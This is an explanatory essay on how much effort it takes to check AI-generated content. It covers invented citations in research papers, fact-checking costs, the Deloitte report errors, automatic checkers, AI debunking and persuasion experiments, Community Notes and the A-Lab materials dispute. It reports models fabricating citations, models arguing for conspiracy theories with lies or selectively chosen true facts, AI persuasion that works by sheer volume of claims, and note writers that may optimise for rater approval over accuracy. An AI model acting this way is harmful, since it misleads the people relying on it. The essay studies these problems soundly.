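Software can usually check whether a source exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four large collections of scientific papers. Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two databases, which settled 95.1% of cases. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped correct titles that the program had misread. The program looked up the remaining 1.54%, about 1.7 million references, in Google Scholar.

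Some genuine references still had no match, because databases are incomplete and authors make typing errors. The researchers therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, rather than trying to decide which individual references were invented. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 1.9% of references, depending on the collection. If the trend held until December, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The estimate is probably low, because the method accepts any reference with a real title.

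Showing that a particular reference is invented takes more work, because the checker has to establish that the source doesn't exist anywhere. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. At one conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Some mixed true and false details. One gave the title and venue of a real paper but named prominent researchers who had not written it, so searching for the title alone would not have exposed it.

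Papers at AI conferences have a similar problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports invented references in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds of the references were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several details wrong.

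These rates come from papers that people submitted under their own names, often after some checking. Language models do far worse alone. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models fabricated between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced. The models' average accuracy in judging whether citations were valid was only 38%, so an existence check should rely on a database rather than a model.

Invented references can go unnoticed even when they are easy to check, because nobody checks them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references in submissions to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also found that, among preprints from the biology server bioRxiv that were later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

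### Support and truth

Suppose a report states that a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, and cites a trial that found this in men over 60. The trial exists but supports only part of the claim. If the report had limited the claim to men over 60, the trial would fully support it, but the claim could still be false if later, larger trials found no benefit.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, requires two verdicts on each claim. The checker decides whether the report's cited sources alone support the claim, and then whether the claim is true, which can involve additional evidence. A source that supports one part of a claim counts as partial support, and a page the checker can't open does not count as a contradiction.

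Language models can do a first check of whether a source supports a claim. The method in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) extracts the claims from a report, pairs each with its cited source, and has a model score the pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support or −1 for none. If a claim has several citations, the model scores each source separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can then get an unfairly low score, because neither page supports all of it. A person checking a citation may have to find one relevant sentence in a 200-page document. A report that quotes the exact passage saves much of this work, because the reader can quickly confirm that the source supports the claim, though not that the claim is true.

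Checking whether claims are true can reveal many errors. For *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), doctoral students verified claims in their own specialties, taken from 20 deep research reports by OpenAI's and Google's systems and an open-source one. Among the test claims that the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported, meaning the wider literature either contradicted them or did not settle them. The share across whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers chose claims that looked important or risky. The systems also date from 2025.

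Ordinary chatbot answers contain many errors too. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from eleven language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Professional annotators found evidence for or against 1,179 of the claims, and 21% of those were false. They couldn't reach a verdict on another 559, even with about nine web pages to consult for each. False information was already circulating on these topics, so this error rate doesn't apply to questions in general.

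Whether a claim is true can also change after a report is finished. Niwa and colleagues classed 46% of their questions as having answers that can change, for example when a company alters a policy. A checker therefore needs to know what date a claim refers to, and may need to recheck a correct report months later.

### Omissions

Checking a report sentence by sentence won't reveal the studies it omits. The claim that a report leaves out nothing important covers everything published on the subject, so to test it properly, the checker has to search the literature independently, which repeats much of the original research. The checker then has to judge which omissions matter, because every report leaves out a great deal for good reasons.

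An omission, like a software vulnerability, is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. If a critic names a large trial that the report omits, a reader can look up the trial in minutes.

Software can help by comparing a report with a list of points that experts say it should cover. This works well for benchmarks, where many systems answer the same questions. Someone who asks a new question usually has no such list, and writing one requires the knowledge they wanted from the report. They can compare reports from several AI systems, but systems that rely on the same search engines may miss the same sources.

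*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), an experiment on climate science, gives some idea of how much an AI draft can leave out. Thirteen authors wrote an assessment with an AI system, whose draft had 26 references. The authors' revisions brought the number to 79, and the final version had 67. They spent about 46 hours logged in to the tool, including time on the outline and the final edit. The number of references is a crude measure, since an added reference may only reinforce a point already in the draft, but the experts evidently thought the draft needed many more sources.

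### Hours of checking for a report that takes minutes

A hypothetical report with 150 claims would take 15 hours to check at six minutes per claim, even if an AI system wrote it in under an hour. The six minutes is an assumption, but two studies give real times.

- In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked a data-driven article with the help of software. They averaged 24.3 minutes and six verdicts each, or about four minutes per verdict. They chose which claims to check, and the time includes reading.
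- Huang and colleagues' benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims. On their test set, the first round of checking accounted for 65.5% of the effort. If the same share applies to the whole benchmark, the first round took about 17 minutes per claim.

| Basis | Minutes per claim | Hours for 150 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 6 | 15 |
| *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, readers with software | 4 | 10 |
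| Huang and colleagues, experts on technical claims | 17 | 42 |

The shortest of these times is about 33 times as long as an 18-minute run, and the longest is about 140 times as long. The longest may be too high for a whole report because the experts worked on important and risky claims. Huang and colleagues also found that a single difficult claim could take hours, so the average depends heavily on how many difficult claims a report contains.

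More than one person may need to check each claim. Niwa and colleagues used three annotators and put the cost at about $7.50 per claim, or $1,125 for 150 claims.

Experts can spend these hours checking and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues secretly mixed 143 claims with known answers into the experts' work. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to make them false. The experts knew that there would be hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, yet they judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, making 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the claims were true, so the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, but would have been wrong about all 23 true ones.

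The experts struggled partly because each had to work through 40 sampled claims in each of three long reports, and in a pilot study people's attention faded as they went on. Their expertise was also narrower than the researchers had expected. A specialist in training language models was slower and less accurate on a report about how such models retrieve documents, even though both subjects are in the same field.

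### The errors in a Deloitte report

A Deloitte report for the Australian government shows how errors can pass several rounds of checking. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its system for enforcing the obligations of people on welfare. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the price at A$439,000. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte did not describe the report as AI-written but said that, shortly before issuing it, staff had used AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten the summary of a court case.

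On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes. Nine were about broken links and the rest were about page numbers, according to emails the department released. This was a weaker test than checking whether each source existed, because a reference to an invented book may not include a link.

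The errors came to light because Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law who was outside the project, knew the subject and alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of the problems, which appears in the department's correspondence. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she had confirmed that neither existed.

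A simple search for the source would not have revealed some of the other errors. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support advice on designing the system in separate modules. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Five days later the journalist pointed out a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order. The case was real, but the order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers.

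The department's staff then went through the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review. Karp (2025) reported in the *Australian Financial Review* that this "quick review" found 59 potential errors. Staff mostly recorded whether they could find a source and whether its details were correct. This took a lot of work but generally did not establish whether the source supported the sentence citing it. The report also cites interviews that the reviewers kept on file, which no outside reader could have checked.

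Deloitte said in its letter that its staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. The firm later apologised to the department in a letter published by the Australian parliament, and acknowledged there that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It carried out a further review under its chief risk officer and supplied a corrected report in September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another version replaced that report in February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

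The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Nobody has published the value of the time that Rudge, the journalist, the department and Deloitte spent finding and correcting the errors. Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings or recommendations. It may be right, but correcting a footnote doesn't show that the source supports the recommendation.

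### Automatic fact-checkers

Most automatic fact-checkers split a text into claims, search for evidence on each and judge whether the evidence supports it. The sentence "It opened in 1932 and cost six million pounds" contains two claims, and the program must work out what "it" refers to before checking either one. Both software and people can miss claims. In *FactReview* (2026), students with reviewing experience found 68% of the claims that people and software together identified in research papers, while the software found 88%.

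SAFE, a 2024 system, breaks an answer into single facts, runs a series of Google searches on each, and judges the fact from the short extracts in the search results. This works for simple facts such as dates of birth, but claims in deep research reports often depend on details scattered through a long paper, which a search extract doesn't show. When Huang and colleagues ran SAFE on their benchmark, it judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and accepted only 41% of the supported ones. Checkers of this kind tend to reject a claim when they can't find evidence for it.

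Huang and colleagues built a more thorough checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report to understand what a claim refers to, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. To save money, it can check up to ten related claims together. The results in the table all use the same underlying model, GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep research system, as a checker.

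| Checker | Agreement with the benchmark's verdicts | Cost per claim | Cost for 150 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | $27 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | $32 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $174 |

With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval's agreement rose to 87.2%, but Huang and colleagues don't give the cost. Their experts earned about $30 an hour, so 42 hours of checking would cost around $1,250. The software costs much less, but $174 is still a lot to spend checking a report that a system wrote in minutes.

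Suppose that 40 of the 150 claims are unsupported, close to the 27% in the benchmark. At its error rates with GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval would flag about 31 of them and pass the other nine. It would also flag about 13 of the 110 supported claims. A person would need over 12 hours to check the 44 flagged claims at 17 minutes each, and would still not know about the nine unsupported claims that passed.

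The agreement figures may also overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. The experts revised the benchmark's verdicts after seeing the verdicts and reasons of several AI checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. These revisions raised the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 90.9%, but they may also have biased the verdicts towards the kind of evidence that DeepFact-Eval finds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that experts recheck the benchmark periodically. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the verdicts in SciFact, an older scientific-claims benchmark built by other researchers. Huang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the disagreements to problems in SciFact itself.

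Automatic checkers can also be least accurate on the claims that matter most. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a model can score well on average despite this weakness.

### Why a short answer is cheaper to check

When the same search technology is used to find one short answer, checking the answer can take less work than finding it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In one question, the task is to identify a video game released in 1992 from clues about other games in the same series. There are thousands of possible games, but a few searches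 are enough to check whether a proposed game fits the clues.

The researchers counted how often language models used the search tool. On BrowseComp, the open-weight model GLM-4.5 made an average of 75.3 calls to find a candidate answer and 18.0 to check one. The difference was smaller on GAIA, an easier benchmark, where it made 17.4 calls to find an answer and 10.6 to check one. Another model, K2, needed almost as many calls to check an answer on GAIA as to find it.

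Extra computing improved accuracy more when it was used to check answers than to generate more of them. With eight attempts per question and a majority vote, GLM-4.5 got 35.7% of a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions right. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more calls. Having the model check its eight answers and give more weight to the ones it was confident in raised accuracy to 45% with only about 100 more calls, though more than half of the final answers were still wrong.

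A BrowseComp question lists the conditions that its answer has to meet. The checker compares one candidate answer with a handful of conditions and can reject it if any condition fails. A request for a long report rarely includes such a list. The system decides which claims to make in the report, and each claim needs its own evidence.

A single search can also supply material for many sentences in a report. If a system makes 75 calls to write a report with 150 claims, checking the report takes more calls than writing it when the average claim needs more than half a call. A checker who only opens the cited pages can save some work when several claims share a source. But to establish that the claims are true, the checker has to look for evidence beyond those pages, and most claims will then need at least one search of their own. If each claim took 18 calls, as a BrowseComp answer did, checking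 the whole report would take 2,700 calls, 36 times as many as writing it.

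## Refuting misinformation

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a remark now known as Brandolini's law. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's book on the psychology of judgement, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, just before he watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi on a talk show.

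Brandolini's law is an adage. He had not measured the order of magnitude, or factor of ten, that it states, and there seems to be no study that measures the ratio. Anecdotes suggest that it can be much higher. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. He had to check each claim, interview experts, transcribe the interviews and write an article that people would want to read. With eight-hour days, that is 96 times as long as making the video. But people repeat stories like this because they are extreme, and some false claims are very easy to refute. For example, a politician can refute a rumour of their death with one public appearance.

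The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a more exact meaning in a 1986 essay. A liar cares what the truth is in order to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only whether a statement serves a purpose, not whether it is true. Bullshit is easy to produce partly because the speaker skips the work of finding anything out. The bullshitter's indifference to truth also makes checking harder, because some of what they say will be true by accident, so a checker can't simply assume the opposite.

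Refuting a claim often takes longer than making it, and a speaker in a live debate can exploit this by making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this the Gish gallop in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. Suppose a speaker makes 20 claims in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to refute. An opponent who also has ten minutes can answer five of them, and the audience hears no reply to the other 15. The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises picking the weakest claim, refuting it thoroughly and telling the audience what the speaker is doing. That may damage the speaker's credibility, but it leaves the other 19 claims unanswered.

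### The claim that vaccines cause autism

Refuting a claim involves finding out that it is false, writing the refutation, and getting it to the people who believed the claim. These steps can take very different amounts of effort, as they did for the claim that vaccines cause autism.

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor had linked the start of the child's problems to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The study had no comparison group, and the paper said it had not proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines instead.

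Children usually get their first MMR dose at about the age when parents begin to notice signs of autism. If 90% of all children get the vaccine and it has no effect on autism, about 90% of autistic children will still have had it, and in many of them the signs will appear soon afterwards. To test whether the vaccine causes autism, researchers therefore had to compare autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, which takes a very large group because autism diagnoses are fairly rare.

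Danish researchers used national health registers to test whether vaccination raises the risk of autism. Their 2002 study of 537,303 children found that the risk in vaccinated children was 0.92 times the risk in unvaccinated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The data were therefore compatible with an increase of up to 24%. No study can rule out an effect of every size, but a second Danish study narrowed the range. It followed 657,461 children and appeared in 2019, 21 years after Wakefield's paper. It found a ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.02, which is compatible with an increase of at most about 2%. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children.

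The second study included about 55,000 times as many children as the original paper. The cost difference was much smaller, because the registers already held the records, but nobody seems to have added up what either side spent.

Separate investigations found what was wrong with the paper itself. The journalist Brian Deer reported in 2004 that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer preparing claims against the vaccine's makers. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, began a hearing in 2007 and found in January 2010 that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. *The Lancet* retracted the paper the following month. Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records and found discrepancies in all 12 cases. Ordinary readers could not have done this, because the records were confidential. The retraction removed the original evidence for the claim, but the cohort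 studies were needed to show that the claim was very probably false.

Writing the refutation took little work by comparison, since the Danish results on the MMR vaccine and autism can be summarised in a paragraph. Reaching people who believed the claim proved much harder. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, by which time the first Danish study had appeared. Many people still believe that vaccines cause autism.

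### Whether corrections work

Researchers call it the backfire effect when a correction makes people believe a false claim more strongly. If corrections usually did this, spending money on refutation would be harmful. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* traces the idea to an early study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some corrections strengthened false beliefs among people whose politics favoured those beliefs.

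Later research has mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues, and none of the corrections backfired. Another theory was that repeating a myth to correct it makes it more familiar, and that people later mistake this familiarity for truth. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration of this was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts.

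*Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce a similar backfire effect from a 2017 study. The researchers measured beliefs before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later. They also asked several questions about each belief, because answers to a single question are unreliable and can make a correction appear to backfire.

Corrections usually help, but people often still rely partly on a false claim after accepting that it is false. Repeating the correction reduces this reliance, as does offering another explanation for what the false claim explained. A change in belief also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues with 1,759 American parents, a correction reduced belief that MMR causes autism, but the parents most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate.

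### AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Responding to each believer's own reasons, instead of giving everyone the same fact sheet, used to take a lot of skilled people's time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a language model could do this. They asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

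The experiment shows that AI can make a tailored refutation very easy to write. It provides less evidence about how hard it is to find out that a claim is false, because people had already investigated most well-known conspiracy theories and the model had learned from their work.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories that nobody had had time to investigate. They ran one experiment with 472 people 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked to a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and others talked to a model about an unrelated topic.

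In both experiments, belief after the debunking conversation was about 7 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale than after the unrelated conversation. It was about 6 points lower than after the list of facts, so the list had very little effect. The debunking conversations may have worked better because they addressed each person's own theory.

Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump. The model used less evidence and logic than in conversations about older theories, and it more often advised people to wait for more information. This advice is sensible, but lowering belief in a theory doesn't establish that it is false. Arguing from a lack of evidence would probably also lower belief in a theory that later turned out to be true.

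The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman. The odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had been through the debunking conversation as among the others. In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment with 872 people, the conversation had no detectable effect a month later on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church, though people who had been through it scored about 3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

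### Using the same models to spread conspiracy theories

The features that make AI useful for debunking could also help people spread false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except in the version with an accuracy instruction. The table gives the average change in belief straight after the conversation, in points out of 100.

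| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given |

The models were not consistently better at lowering average belief in the theories than at raising it. They should have been if truth had a natural advantage, because the theories were overwhelmingly false. GPT-4o did about equally well at both, while some newer models were better at raising belief and others at lowering it. GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue for it.

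True claims did better on two other measures. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The researchers asked people who talked to the four newer models to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting a theory had much smaller effects on posting. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody published these posts.

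Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Some of the effect remained because the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers may therefore find that every sentence is correct even though the conclusion is wrong.

Corrections also worked. When a second conversation pointed out the false claims the unrestricted GPT-4o had made, belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers knew exactly who had been misled and could correct them within minutes, while someone correcting a false claim online rarely knows who believed it. The study measured beliefs only on the same day, so it doesn't show how long either effect lasts.

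### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the issues in advance and win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

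The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly eight times as many as debaters who had received extra coaching. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This is much like a Gish gallop, except that many of the claims may be true. In the fact-checking study described earlier, readers with software took about four minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take about two and a half hours, roughly ten times as long as a typical 14-minute conversation. That ratio happens to match Brandolini's figure. At the 17 minutes that experts needed for each technical claim, checking would take 45 times as long as the conversation.

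Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong. How much they thought the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers did not randomly vary accuracy, so this evidence is weaker than that from the conspiracy experiments, but it also suggests that true claims have no automatic advantage.

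Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, AI got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while professional fundraisers got people to give 7 pence more. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

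The corrections to conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study faded less, but that study followed people for only two months and dealt with factual claims, on which people may have less reason to return to their old views. Both studies also relied on paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and refutations that are easy to produce are of little use to people who never start one.

### Community Notes

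The social network X shows corrections to people who have not asked for them. In its Community Notes system, volunteers propose short, sourced notes for misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

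In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher, and the advantage was smaller among raters nearer the political extremes. But only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their system could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

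The AI was also more likely to write notes that raters considered unnecessary, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its advantage was largest on subjects such as health, where good sources already exist, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. This fits the evidence from the debunking experiments that AI is most useful once somebody else has established the facts.

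X's own AI writer works on a much larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful. It used only 22% of the ratings, or about a quarter as many per helpful note as all other writers combined. It needs fewer ratings partly because it predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and deletes its own notes when the early ratings are poor.

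The savings matter because someone has to check corrections too. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. AI can write any number of notes, but the volunteers who rate them have limited time. X trains its AI writer partly on what raters have liked before, so its notes may become more popular with raters without becoming more accurate. An earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

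Notes reduce the spread of posts. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but the total effect depends on how quickly the note appears. If 80% of a post's reposts come before the note, a 46% reduction in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total. In June 2026, the typical post was three hours old when it entered the fastest of the feeds that supply posts to AI note writers, and a note still had to be written and rated.

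## Testing new experimental claims

Fact-checkers can refute a rumour quickly once someone has established the facts. Nobody has yet established the facts for a new experimental result, and doing so may mean making the material again, growing the cells again or running another trial. Sometimes rechecking the original data is enough, which requires far fewer resources. But even that can take longer than the experiments did, as it did for an automated laboratory in California.

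### How the A-Lab identified its materials

Computers can predict new crystals much faster than chemists can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of up to 2.2 million. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots and AI to try making predicted materials, so it began as a way of checking such predictions. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its first long run. They chose 58 compounds that a public database listed as theoretical and stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products. In 17 days the A-Lab did 353 experiments, and the team reported that it had made 41 of the 58 compounds. (At that speed, trying all 2.2 million predictions would take about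 1,800 years.)

Each success was itself a claim that someone had to check, because a new powder doesn't come with a label. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, in which an instrument directs X-rays at a powder and records the angles at which they emerge most strongly. The angles of these peaks depend on the distances between atoms in the crystal, and their heights depend partly on which elements sit where. A scan took eight minutes, and software then interpreted it:

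- For each target, the software simulated the patterns that the target and known compounds of the same elements would produce, and trained a neural network on them.
- A hundred variants of the network voted on which compounds were in the sample.
- A second program carried out Rietveld refinement, which means adjusting a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

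The A-Lab counted an attempt as successful if the target made up more than half of the product.

### What the critics found

The paper appeared in *Nature* on 29 November 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon posted on X that it had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then offered to work with him on a full analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes.

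| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common error concerns compositional disorder. In the structure predicted for MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed positions, but chemists already knew a compound with the same composition in which the two metals share positions at random. Random mixing is hard to represent in the calculations behind the predictions, so the database contains only ordered versions.

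An ordered and a disordered crystal can have almost the same diffraction pattern, though the order sometimes adds a small extra peak. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ should have one at about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's data has none there. For another compound, the extra peak would be at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees. Five of the claimed materials were ordered versions of lead and antimony compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

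A material is new only if it differs from every known one. The main database of inorganic crystal structures has about 200,000 entries and is incomplete. In practice, a chemist only needs to rule out the known compounds that could plausibly form from the ingredients, but has to think of them first. Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab's analysis mostly looked for evidence that the target was present and didn't test whether known materials would explain the diffraction pattern equally well.

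### The time and expertise it took

Leeman and colleagues' preprint (2024) came out on 8 January, 40 days after the *Nature* paper, which is more than twice the length of the A-Lab's 17-day run. Neither figure measures labour, since building the A-Lab took far longer than the run and the seven critics presumably had other work. They don't say how many hours they spent.

The A-Lab team could have saved the critics some of those hours by publishing its original measurements as data files, which would have taken very little effort. Instead, the critics had to convert graphs in the paper's supplementary material back into numbers. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted error. They acknowledge that their data were lower quality than the original and that others could improve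 on their fits.

The expertise was harder to replace. Refinement software reports how closely a model fits, but a close fit doesn't establish that the model is right. A missing small peak can refute the claim that a crystal is ordered, while a peak of the same size from an impurity may hardly matter. To tell the difference, a chemist has to know which alternatives are plausible and what each would predict. *Nature*'s reviewers had accepted the paper. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World that it still took a knowledgeable human to determine from such data what the laboratory had made.

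### The authors' reply

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he supplied new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The formal reply took over two years. In an *Author Correction* that Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates to January 2026, the team explains that by "new" it meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. The paper had first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data, then re-analysed the other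 40 reported successes by hand. It confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis. (The 36 are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which left out compounds that made up less than half of the product.)

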